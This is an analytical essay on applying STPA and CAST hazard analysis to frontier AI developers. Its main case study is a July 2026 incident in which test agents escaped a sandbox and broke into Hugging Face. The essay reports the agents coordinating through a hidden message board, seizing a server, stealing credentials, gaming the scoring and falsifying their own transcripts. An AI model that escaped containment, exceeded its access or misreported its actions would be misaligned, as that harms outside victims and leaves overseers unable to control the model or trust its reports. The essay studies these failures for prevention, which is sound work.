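Lawmakers could go further than any of these three texts. A law could require all frontier developers to assess risks, have outsiders test their models and host evaluators inside their companies. It could also let the government block risky training and make a developer wait 60 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Hazard analysis could contribute to the mandatory assessments, and the evaluators inside the companies could see how people actually work, which a FRAM study needs. The same methods could test the law before it took effect. A government that can block training is a controller, and its order could come too late if officials learned about a run only after it had finished. A 60-day waiting period could end before the evaluators had finished their tests. Legislators could address both problems by requiring companies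 to give notice before a large run and by ending the waiting period only when the tests are complete.

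## Does it help to prepare for incidents and to learn from them?

Hazard analysis can help a developer plan its response before an incident, and can help investigators work out afterwards why nobody prevented it. Both uses are relevant to the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has published an unusually full account of the incident, including some of what its staff knew at each point.

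### Turning loss scenarios into response plans

A loss scenario provides most of the script for an exercise. To rehearse the hypothetical company's Friday-night scenario, an organiser would send the duty engineer the alert but not the test result showing that the model can break into the network. The organiser would note whether the engineer asks about recent tests, whom the engineer phones, and how long it takes to halt the session. If the engineer leaves a note for Thursday's meeting, the company learns about the problem without losing any code.

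In an emergency, the control structure is useful as a directory. It should show who can halt each model, who can cut its network connection, and who takes over if that person doesn't answer. It should also list every running copy of the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On July 29 it shut down another version it had since found.

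Most safety constraints are about preventing a hazard or getting out of one. Carlucci and colleagues also wrote a third kind, for what a company must do once a loss has occurred. A response plan could start from these:

| After a loss, the company must | What the plan has to settle in advance | How to rehearse it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a model that was too capable for its safeguards, audit what it did, and restart it only after validating the safeguards against the abilities it has shown | Who approves the restart, and on what evidence | Ask a manager to approve a restart when the audit is half finished and a deadline is near |
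| Halt a model that acted faster than its overseers could respond, and review everything it did in that time | Where the records are, and who can read that many | Hide one harmful action in a day's records and see whether the reviewers find it |
| If the normal shutdown doesn't work, stop the model another way, such as by isolating the network or revoking its credentials | Who can do this, and what else would stop working | Disable the normal shutdown on a trial system and time the alternative |

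Staff also need a plan for harm that spreads outside the company. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compared the recent AI escapes with industrial accidents. Emergency crews at a chemical spill find out where the plume is heading before they treat anyone. The equivalent for an escaped agent is to find out which other organisations it has reached and warn them, even before the company knows how the agent got out.

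An exercise tests only the situations that somebody thought of, and a company that has rehearsed the wrong ones may become too confident. But some preparations are useful in almost any incident, such as a current list of running models and a person who answers the phone.

### What governments lack

Government preparation has received less attention than company safety policies. In 2025, the research institute RAND published two reports on it. One covered emergency preparedness for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system, and the other argued for response planning and offered an outline.

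A year later, the United States still had no federal rule requiring companies to report on their internal models or on incidents involving them, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's policy memo on the July incident, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (2026). The institute recommends standard procedures that specify what such a report contains, who gets it and when. It also wants federal and state agencies to get better at receiving reports securely, verifying them and assessing them.

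In STPA's terms, the government is a controller with very little feedback. In July, the FBI heard about the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face, which contacted the bureau before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Even with better reporting, the agency that received a report would need a plan for using it. Officials would need to know who may see the confidential details, which other companies to warn, and whether they have the power to order anything. They could also arrange help for victims in advance. Hugging Face reported that restrictions on the leading commercial AI models hindered its defence. An attacked company might need rapid access to a model without those restrictions, which would be hard to negotiate during an attack.

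### How CAST works

A CAST investigation of an accident or near miss has five parts:

1. **Collect the basic facts.** Investigators define the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraint that should have prevented the hazard. They record what happened without yet saying why or whose fault it was.
2. **Draw the control structure** as it was at the time, including the managers and regulators who were supposed to keep the hazard from arising.
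3. **Examine each controller.** Investigators ask what each one did or failed to do, what it believed, what information it had, and why its choice seemed reasonable.
4. **Look for problems that affect the whole structure,** such as poor communication, commercial pressure, or a gradual change that nobody reviewed.
5. **Recommend changes,** give each one an owner, and check later whether it worked.

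The third part is meant to counter hindsight. After an accident, it is easy to see which warning mattered, but the people on duty saw it among many others that came to nothing. "The engineer should have stopped the test" is true but doesn't help prevent the next accident. Investigators need to know why a competent engineer let it continue, because another in the same position would probably do the same.

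CAST does not look for a single root cause. A presentation published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, explains why using the example of smoking. Some people who get lung cancer have never smoked, so on a strict chain-of-events view smoking would not cause lung cancer. Similarly, an organisational problem such as understaffing can make accidents more likely without being the direct cause of any particular one.

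Researchers have used CAST where no machine was at fault. A 2025 thesis listed by MIT applied it to suicide and substance abuse among sailors during the refit of an American aircraft carrier. For AI, Carnegie Mellon University's *Applications of CAST to Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (2025) outlined a project to study AI incidents and the losses they caused.

There appears to be no published CAST study of the Hugging Face incident. The analysis below applies CAST to OpenAI's account, and its explanations of people's choices are inferences unless attributed to OpenAI.

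### What happened in July 2026

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software packages, then entered Hugging Face's systems using credentials left exposed online and weaknesses in the systems themselves.

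OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the following sequence:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Left messages for one another on the package server and reached the internet | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the server | Investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop |
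| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it went down | Found that agents had taken control of the server, and took it offline |
| July 7 | | Restarted the cyber tests on a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 17 | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its breach had affected OpenAI's data |
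| July 19 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | Connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face, and made the incident public |

The agents caused the outage, and some staff had seen the agents' messages weeks earlier. This corrects part of the account by Küsters, who wrote that an unrelated outage had revealed the message-sharing.

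In a CAST analysis, the main loss is that agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. The hazard is that agents capable of cyber-attacks could reach systems outside the test. OpenAI's controllers included the research teams, the on-call staff who handled alerts, and the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

### Why did each decision seem reasonable?

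The team that saw the messages in May knew that agents were using the server in a way nobody had intended. OpenAI doesn't say whom the team told. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The team may have seen the behaviour as ordinary cheating, which researchers correct all the time in training. According to OpenAI, most such cheating involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. A researcher would see a fault in the training task, where a security engineer might have seen an unauthorised route out of the sandbox.

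On June 27, the on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. They apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access the day before, because OpenAI first describes responders finding evidence of that on July 5. The on-call staff advised against stopping the test. Since ExploitGym requires agents to attack software, an alert about an attack may have seemed like a sign that the test was working. Staff who investigate an alert usually want to know its source, and this one came from a test that the company had approved.

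OpenAI says that staff "advised" that stopping was not required, so it is unclear who made the decision. An investigator would ask who had the authority to stop the test, whether that person heard about the message board, and what evidence would have been enough to stop it. The investigator would also ask what the consequences of a delay would have been, and who would have had to justify delaying.

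By July 5, the responders knew that agents had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. These steps would be sensible after an ordinary break-in, because they shut the intruder out. But OpenAI then restarted the same kind of test, with agents that had the same reasons to look for a way out. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, within about a day of the restart.

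The leaders lacked the information that would have made the restart look dangerous. If they had known that agents had been exchanging messages and reaching the internet since May, they might have seen the hole in the server as one result of a wider problem. Two groups of staff had seen the message board by then, but the people responsible for incident response had not learned why it mattered.

For the next few days, nobody at OpenAI seems to have faced a decision, because nobody knew that the agents were out. The agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems early on July 11, more than three days after they got back onto the internet. OpenAI already had AI systems that read its agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it used them mainly on internal coding and less on research tests like this one.

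On July 17, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim of the breach. It had no known evidence that its own models were involved. But it had discovered less than two weeks earlier that its agents could take over a server, and a good response plan might have included asking whether one of them could have caused the breach.

The last delay is easier to measure. An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

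17:37 − 12:03 = 5 hours 34 minutes

At 14:43, agents stole credentials and used them to read 956 of the company's stored secrets. OpenAI later set a 30-minute limit for the most serious alerts. If that limit had applied to this alert, staff would have had to rule out a false alarm or pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the theft.

### What OpenAI changed

These decisions share some causes. Staff treated unusual behaviour as either a fault in a test or a security problem, and had no common way of connecting the two. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, saying that such behaviour does not always fit traditional safety or security categories and may need specialists from several teams. It also accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

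OpenAI is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The rules will specify which teams must take part and who may decide to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify others or approve a restart. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

A CAST analysis would recommend much the same changes, and OpenAI has not said that it used CAST, so a careful company can evidently find them without it. An analyst using CAST would still ask some questions that the published account leaves open, such as who decided against stopping the test in June and what the criteria were for restarting it in July. CAST would also require someone to check that the new rules work. For example, the company could have a researcher report a harmless but odd exchange between agents and see whether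 the incident response leaders hear about it that day.

### What the independent investigators could see

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' side of the incident. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents had joined the board, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

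Many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Such tasks made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes that would show they had completed their tasks. They expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the codes, so they did not simply submit them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without leaving the sandbox. In STAMP's terms, the agents were controllers with a false belief about the scoring system they were trying to influence.

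OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to their tasks. If that is what they were doing, developers should keep answers off outside websites to prevent similar incidents. Removing impossible tasks and watching for attempts to study the scoring would help more if the agents were trying to fool the scoring system.

METR did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned changes, because the agreed scope excluded them. Outside investigators have therefore examined the agents but not the organisation, and only OpenAI has described what its staff knew and decided. OpenAI could also redact the published report, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where it noted otherwise.

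### What investigators need to keep

AI incidents can produce more records than people can read. If each of the 1,300 transcripts contained only a million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 72,000 hours, or 36 years of full-time work, to read them all. METR's investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

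In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had also falsified some of the recorded actions, so the transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but investigators might have missed falsifications that were better hidden. A company therefore needs to keep a copy of its records where the agents can't alter it.

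Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, proposed a framework for deciding what to keep. Like CAST, it draws on work in system safety, but it concentrates on why an agent behaved as it did. They divide the possible causes into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Example from the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and methods, standing instructions, and the software around the model | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools in unintended ways |
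| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Impossible tasks and a server that all the agents shared |
| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | A false belief about how the test was scored |

Ezell and colleagues say investigators need logs of the agent's activity, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools it used to test these explanations. They want developers to keep this material and provide it on request, because public incident databases rarely contain information as sensitive as an agent's reasoning.

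A CAST investigator would also need records of what people knew and did. For the June 27 incident, these would include the alert, the responders' notes and messages to managers, and any written rule about when to stop a test. Companies should save this material early, since people's memories of what they knew will change once they learn how the incident ended.

### An alignment failure or a lapse of security?

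Different explanations of the incident lead to different remedies. Many AI safety researchers see it mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not behave as their developer intended. There is good evidence for this. OpenAI found that cheating increased during the training that led to the main model involved, and that the training sometimes rewarded it. METR found that agents joined the attack even though their reasoning described it as outside their task and unethical.

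Many security specialists blame a lack of basic precautions. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the warning signs OpenAI missed and the gaps in its monitoring and governance. On this view, OpenAI knew its agents could attack software, but still gave them a shared server with a route to the internet, and did not react strongly enough when they used it.

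An essay from AI as Normal Technology, a publication that argues for treating AI like other powerful technologies, takes a position between the two. It agrees that OpenAI failed to use known methods that would have prevented the break-in. But it holds that applying old security methods is not enough, because agents will get harder to control as they become more capable. It recommends more research on control, better tools, and organisational changes so that staff use them. It also argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do.

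The timeline gives some support to each explanation. Better alignment would have reduced the number of attackers, but perhaps not to zero. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce models' tendency to attack its infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 agents that joined the attack would leave about seven. That might have been enough, since one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others.

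Better security would have helped too, although fixing the known flaws was not enough. OpenAI blocked the routes it had discovered by July 6, and the agents found another that nobody had known about. Disconnecting the test completely from the internet would have been safer, because it would not have depended on finding every flaw first.

Neither explanation does much to show why the test continued after June 27 and resumed on July 7. The essay's emphasis on organisation does help to show why, and it is the closest of the three to a CAST analysis. But the agents might still have escaped if OpenAI had stopped the test on June 27, repaired the server and started again a week later. Stopping would have helped only if the company had used the time to find out how long the agents had been communicating and what they could do.

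### Did the June study see it coming?

Carlucci and colleagues published their study of an imaginary developer in June 2026, before the public knew about any of these events. They listed eight hazards, and a comparison with OpenAI's account gives a mixed result:

| Hazard in the June study | What happened at OpenAI | Match |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has more permissions than its task requires | Shared credentials for fetching software also let agents leave messages | Good |
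| People use the AI's work without checking it independently | This played no known part | None |
| Only automated systems filter the information that reaches people | People investigated the alerts themselves and misjudged their importance | None |
| Safeguards do not match the model's abilities | Agents found unknown flaws and got past the network limits | Good |
| The AI's task goes beyond what the company has validated | Many tasks were impossible, but a test of maximum ability is supposed to push a model's limits | Partial |
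| The AI acts faster than people can detect and intervene | The break-in ended six days before the July 19 alert | Good |
| The AI influences its own evaluation or monitoring | Agents falsified some transcripts and tried to fool the scoring | Partial |
| Technical dependencies prevent a safe shutdown | OpenAI found one version of the model late, but reported no such dependency | None |

Some of the detailed scenarios match better than the hazards do. In one, a controller sees the system's behaviour accurately but doesn't recognise it as a threat, because it is not the kind of harm the controller has learned to look for. This closely resembles what happened on June 27. The constraint on restarting a model would have required OpenAI to validate its safeguards against everything the agents had shown they could do. Before the July 7 restart, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, but its account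 doesn't mention a wider test.

The biggest omission is cooperation between agents. The researchers' background description of a developer mentions that models might discover unmonitored ways to communicate, but none of the eight hazards covers this, and their STPA diagram has only one agent. At OpenAI, agents working together achieved things that METR thinks they probably could not have achieved alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

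The study also left out harm to outsiders. All six of its losses fall on the developer, such as lost revenue or damage to its reputation, so the break-in at Hugging Face would count only through its consequences for OpenAI. Not every difference is a mistake, because the researchers chose this boundary deliberately and were studying a coding agent at work, not a test of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. But the comparison illustrates a warning in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters. A STAMP analysis is valid only within the boundary its analysts draw, and a detailed analysis can make people forget what lies outside it.

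Hindsight also makes the matches look more impressive than they are. "Safeguards do not match the model's abilities" would describe almost any escape, and with eight hazards and 35 types of scenario, at least one was likely to fit. The researchers didn't rank their findings, so a manager at OpenAI who read the study in June would have had no reason to start with the package server.

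## How good is the evidence from other industries?

OpenAI's July incident is a single case, but other industries have used STPA for years. Their engineers report that it has found dangerous flaws that other methods missed, though most of the detailed reports come from people who developed or teach the method. There is much less evidence that it has reduced accidents.

### Google's pilot

In 2021 Tim Falzone, a Google engineer, and John Thomas of MIT, Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, described a trial of STPA at Google that aimed to make the company's online services more reliable. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on the analysis part-time for five months. Falzone and Thomas concluded that finding the same defects in advance "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

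If each engineer spent half the week on it, the trial took about five months of one person's time, a small effort if it would have prevented four major outages. But people involved in the trial judged that it would have prevented them, and they did so after the incidents, when they already knew which defects had mattered. Beforehand, the same defects would have been entries in a longer list, and someone would have had to decide to fix them. The result also doesn't show whether another method, or an ordinary design review, would have found them.

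*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) explains how one outage happened. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service can use, and a program lowers the limit if a service consistently uses less. In 2021 the program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it scheduled a cut to below what the service needed. The cut did not take effect for several weeks, so that people had time to object, but nobody was notified, and it eventually caused a significant outage.

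The program did what its designers intended. Engineers had worked hard on how it calculated new limits, but they understood less about the usage figures it relied on. Analysts using STPA would examine those figures because they ask what could cause the program to underestimate a service's needs. Falzone and Treynor Sloss don't say whether Google's analysts asked this before or after the outage.

They report that STPA has since found hundreds of scenarios in Google's systems, that each analysis took some engineer-weeks, and that Google dealt with the scenarios before they caused outages. They don't give outage rates for the systems before and after analysis, or for similar systems that nobody analysed. Such a comparison would need care because Google has used STPA on some of its most complex systems, which might have more outages than the rest even if the method worked well.

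### Tests on certified aircraft

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more detailed evaluation, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 specialists took part, from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. They learned STPA and applied it to aircraft systems that had already passed the standard safety assessments. They did not see records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service until afterwards.

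One of the systems shuts down an engine that is stuck at high thrust while the aircraft is on the ground. An STPA analyst would ask why it might give that command in the air, and one answer is that it has wrongly registered a landing. *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* (vanHoudt and Thomas, 2025) describes three design flaws that could make software shut down both engines. The first required two failures and the second required one. The third required no failures, only that someone moved the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

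The service records included two cases, in 2016 and 2018, in which this kind of system shut down both engines. Neither led to an accident. In 2018 the aircraft landed but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines, and maintenance staff could not find the problem because no part had failed. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws behind both events exactly matched the STPA findings.

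This is good evidence that STPA can find serious flaws that professionals using standard methods have missed. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the reported findings don't include how many flaws the participants listed in total, how many of those were real, or which known problems they failed to find.

The participants also gave their opinions of the method:

| Question | Yes | No | No answer |
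|---|---|---|---|
| Should safety assessments incorporate STPA? | 87% | 0% | 13% |
| Will they do so in future? | 75% | 12% | 13% |
| Would STPA have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice? | 69% | 6% | 25% |

The percentages are consistent with a group of 16, with 11 answering yes to the last question. The respondents know aircraft certification well, but they had discussed what went wrong with the 737 MAX before they answered. The evaluation was also not fully independent, since Thomas co-wrote the handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors at the FAA.

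Thomas took part in a similar exercise at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2021. According to MIT's summary, staff who learned STPA in seminars and workshops found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had missed.

### Comparisons with older methods

In a fair comparison, equally skilled teams would analyse the same system by different methods, without knowing its faults. Leveson considers a 2022 study by Jamal, Arif, Arooj and Thomas to be the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP, a structured team review of departures from a design. The study covered a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team had done a HAZOP before the plant opened, and the plant later had a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team then analysed the system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the opening.

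| | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Experts in the method, many of whom knew the plant in detail | Experts in the method, less familiar with the plant, and fewer than half as many |
| Time | Standard schedule | Less than half as long |
| Results | 436 recommended actions | No total in Leveson's account |
| Missing design requirement that contributed to the fire | Missed | Found |

The missing requirement was to cut off a gas supply when one of the plant's reactors shut down. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves. The STPA team also found gaps in the automatic controls, and ways a person and a machine could give conflicting commands.

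The study's design favoured STPA in one important way, because HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire before the STPA team started. Suppose each method finds 80 of every 100 dangerous flaws, and a flaw one method misses is no harder for the other to find. HAZOP would miss 20 flaws, and STPA would find 16 of them. A study of only those 20 would score STPA at 80% and HAZOP at zero, even though the methods are equally good. The aircraft evaluation has the same weakness, because standard methods had already missed the flaws that shut down the engines.

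Leveson also co-wrote a 2016 comparison of STPA with a separate traditional analysis of a military helicopter's warning system. STPA found all the causes listed in the traditional analysis, as well as others involving design flaws, human behaviour and interactions between parts.

Researchers outside MIT have had more mixed results. In 2015 Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner, of the University of Stuttgart, ran a controlled experiment in which 21 students used STPA, fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but it took beginners longer. Sulaman and colleagues later compared STPA with FMEA on a car's collision-avoidance system and concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

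These studies avoid choosing a system because an older method had failed on it, but they have limits of their own. Students are not experienced safety engineers, and a requirement on a list is not an accident prevented. (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner were also not permanently independent of the developers, as they published a study with Thomas the following year.)

### Leveson's case for the method

Leveson acknowledged in 2026 that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP. The argument for STPA therefore depends heavily on Leveson's claim that more accidents now happen without any part breaking.

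Rising and Leveson (2018) argue in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* that engineers usually leave software out of fault trees for rockets, so a tree can look complete even though software has contributed to many modern launch accidents.

The reasoning is plausible, and the engine shutdowns are a good example of what it predicts. But the reasoning only shows that STPA directs analysts to look for causes that some older methods leave out. A team using STPA might still overlook many of those causes, or miss faults it would have caught with an FMEA.

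Leveson adds that published comparisons have often been unfair to STPA because they compared HAZOP experts with STPA beginners and used very simple systems. That could explain some of the weaker results. Thomas and Van Houdt say that an STPA team typically needs a qualified facilitator and has limited success without one, and that qualifying usually takes years of experience on large projects.

A company trying STPA for the first time may not have anyone qualified in it, so the studies of beginners may be a better guide to what the company would achieve. Also, if supporters of STPA blame every poor result on an inexperienced team, no comparison can count against the method unless the researchers define "qualified" before they start.

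In a January 2026 paper on healthcare, Leveson goes further and says that a systems approach has significantly decreased accident rates in many industries, particularly aviation. Flying has become safer over the decades, but aircraft, pilot training, navigation and maintenance have all changed too, so we can't tell from an industry-wide fall in accidents how much STPA contributed. A better test would compare manufacturers or airlines that used STPA with similar ones that didn't.

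### Do different analysts get the same results?

Another criticism is that the results depend too much on who does the analysis. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) wrote that STPA had no formal structure and that people had applied it ad hoc. The handbook and later guidance have since made the steps more precise.

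In a 2022 paper in *Ergonomics*, Adam Hulme and colleagues tested STPA and two other systems-based methods. They examined whether analysts got the same results when they repeated an analysis, and how well the results matched a reference standard. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. The results of two different analysts would probably vary at least as much as those of one analyst repeating the work.

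Carlucci and colleagues reply that analysts normally differ when they use qualitative methods, which are designed to make judgements open to inspection without removing them. For example, if an analyst leaves the night-shift engineer out of the control structure, a colleague can notice and ask why. This is a good reason to record the analysis carefully, but the record helps only if the reviewer knows the company well enough to notice what is missing.

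Two separate analyses would be a stronger check, and comparing them can help estimate how many loss scenarios exist. Suppose one team finds 30 scenarios and another finds 40, with 20 in common. The second team has found two-thirds of the first team's scenarios. If it has also found two-thirds of all scenarios, there are about 60 in total.

40 ÷ ⅔ = 60 scenarios in total

The teams have found 50 scenarios between them (30 + 40 − 20), so about ten are still missing. The number missing is probably higher than that, because a scenario that is hard for one team to find is often hard for the other too.

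### Why wide use is weak evidence

STPA is well established in aviation, defence and the car industry, although Leveson says it is less common in chemical plants and similar industries, where HAZOP dominates. SAE International's 2025 STPA standard, J3307, is one of several guides to the method for engineers, and ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) gives guidance on it to aviation safety experts. The FAA has covered the method in its internal certification training for years, and the European aviation authority has used it in projects and rule-making.

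Official acceptance is less complete than this list suggests. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the FAA still had no guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA as part of a safety assessment. The specialists in their project did not speak for their agencies. According to a note accompanying *STPA for Software Systems*, a talk by Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, Barroso has applied STPA and CAST to dozens of Google's systems. Google, however, describes itself as "exploring" the theory behind them.

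A standard can help a company carry out an STPA properly and help an auditor check it, but publishing one doesn't test whether the method prevents accidents. Companies may adopt a method because a customer asks for it, or because their engineers find it useful for explaining a design. Rising and Leveson say fault trees are the most widely used method of hazard analysis in aerospace, and suggest that people like them for their simplicity. If popularity were good evidence that a method works, it would support fault trees, which Leveson wants to replace.

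Published reports also give a selective picture. Most of the works that Thomas and Van Houdt cite are talks at workshops on STAMP and STPA, where people who tried the method and gave it up are unlikely to speak. Some successes may stay private too. The specialists in the aviation project pointed out that a company has little reason to tell a regulator about new dangers that the standard methods would have missed.

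### How much carries over to AI developers?

Google's experience is the closest to that of a frontier AI developer, because its systems are largely software and it also develops frontier models. But its published work with STPA concerns the reliability of services such as Google Cloud and its internal networks, not the safety of its frontier models. Google's software engineers found training examples such as the crash of the Mars Polar Lander interesting but could not see how they applied to their own work, so the company decided to develop its own course.

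The flaws STPA found in software and aircraft resemble some problems an AI developer could have. Google's program cut a service's capacity because of a wrong usage figure, and an aircraft could shut down its own engines because its systems wrongly registered it as on the ground. Similarly, a release committee could leave a dangerous model in use because its members had never seen a test result. STPA would probably find some such flaws in a developer's arrangements for monitoring, access and shutdown.

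It is harder to say how much STPA would add to the processes that AI developers use now, because none of these studies compares them. In aviation, STPA found flaws in systems that had already been through long and demanding safety assessments. AI developers mostly describe expert workshops and internal discussions, so a systematic method might find more flaws that they have missed. But some of the improvement might come from using any systematic method, in which case HAZOP or a careful bow-tie analysis could provide part of it.

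A developer would also have to act on the results. Google's engineers could fit repairs into the company's normal planning, and aviation regulators can require changes to a design. OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the tests continued.

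## Can it cope with what is unusual about frontier AI?

Developers replace frontier models every few months, and some models behave differently in tests. Engineers don't face either problem with an aircraft, which stays much the same for years after they have analysed it. STPA also gives no estimate of how likely a loss is, and it covers only the losses and controllers that the analysts chose to include.

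### Multiplying along a chain

The main alternative is quantitative risk modelling, in which analysts divide a route to harm into steps, estimate the probability of each one and multiply. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyber-attack in which criminals or spies use AI. For each kind, they combined four estimates:

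expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team also calculated the chance of success by multiplying probabilities. It divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated how likely each step was to succeed if the previous one had.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year. An attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim $1 million.

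20 × 10 × 0.5⁴ × $1 million = $12.5 million a year

If the experts are unsure about the steps, and think the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the result is much less certain:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6% | $5.1 million |
| 50% | 6.3% | $12.5 million |
| 60% | 13.0% | $25.9 million |

For each step, the highest figure is 1.5 times the lowest, but the highest expected loss is about five times the lowest. If the number of attempts and the damage could each be half or double the best guess, the expected loss could range from $1.3 million to $104 million.

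Those are the extremes. To find out which results are likely, analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are unrelated, high and low values partly cancel out, so most results fall well inside the range.

But the errors may be related. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that an AI model good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. In the example above, suppose each step's chance of success is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. If these chances vary independently, all four are 60% only one time in 16. If they move together, all four are 60% half the time, and the average expected loss rises from $12.5 million to $15.5 million. Most current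 risk models ignore such links, and estimating them takes a lot of work, since ten quantities make 45 pairs. Murray and colleagues preserved some of the links by taking all the values in each run from the same expert.

They found that the AI available in October 2025 increased the expected loss for seven of the nine kinds of attack, but human experts estimated AI's effect for only one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part, and each of the nine had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team used estimates from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five different cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware case, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's. The human experts and the AI mostly agreed on the probabilities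 but disagreed on quantities such as the number of attackers.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers partly so that experts could see exactly where they disagree. This is an advantage over a purely verbal analysis, in which two experts might both call a step "possible" without noticing that one would put it at 20% and the other at 60%.

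### Why loss of control is harder to quantify

Carlucci and colleagues considered this approach for their study of a coding agent and rejected it for three reasons. There is no established way to divide a loss of control into steps, as MITRE ATT&CK does for cyber-attacks. No catastrophic loss of control has happened, so there is no past frequency to start from. Tests of what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do, are too immature to supply reliable numbers.

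A short record without catastrophes is weak evidence that they are rare. Three years without one would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one a year, which nobody would accept. Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, may eventually help analysts estimate how often agents escape from a sandbox. Analysts would still have to guess how often an escape leads to a catastrophe, and that guess would account for most of the uncertainty in the estimated rate of catastrophes.

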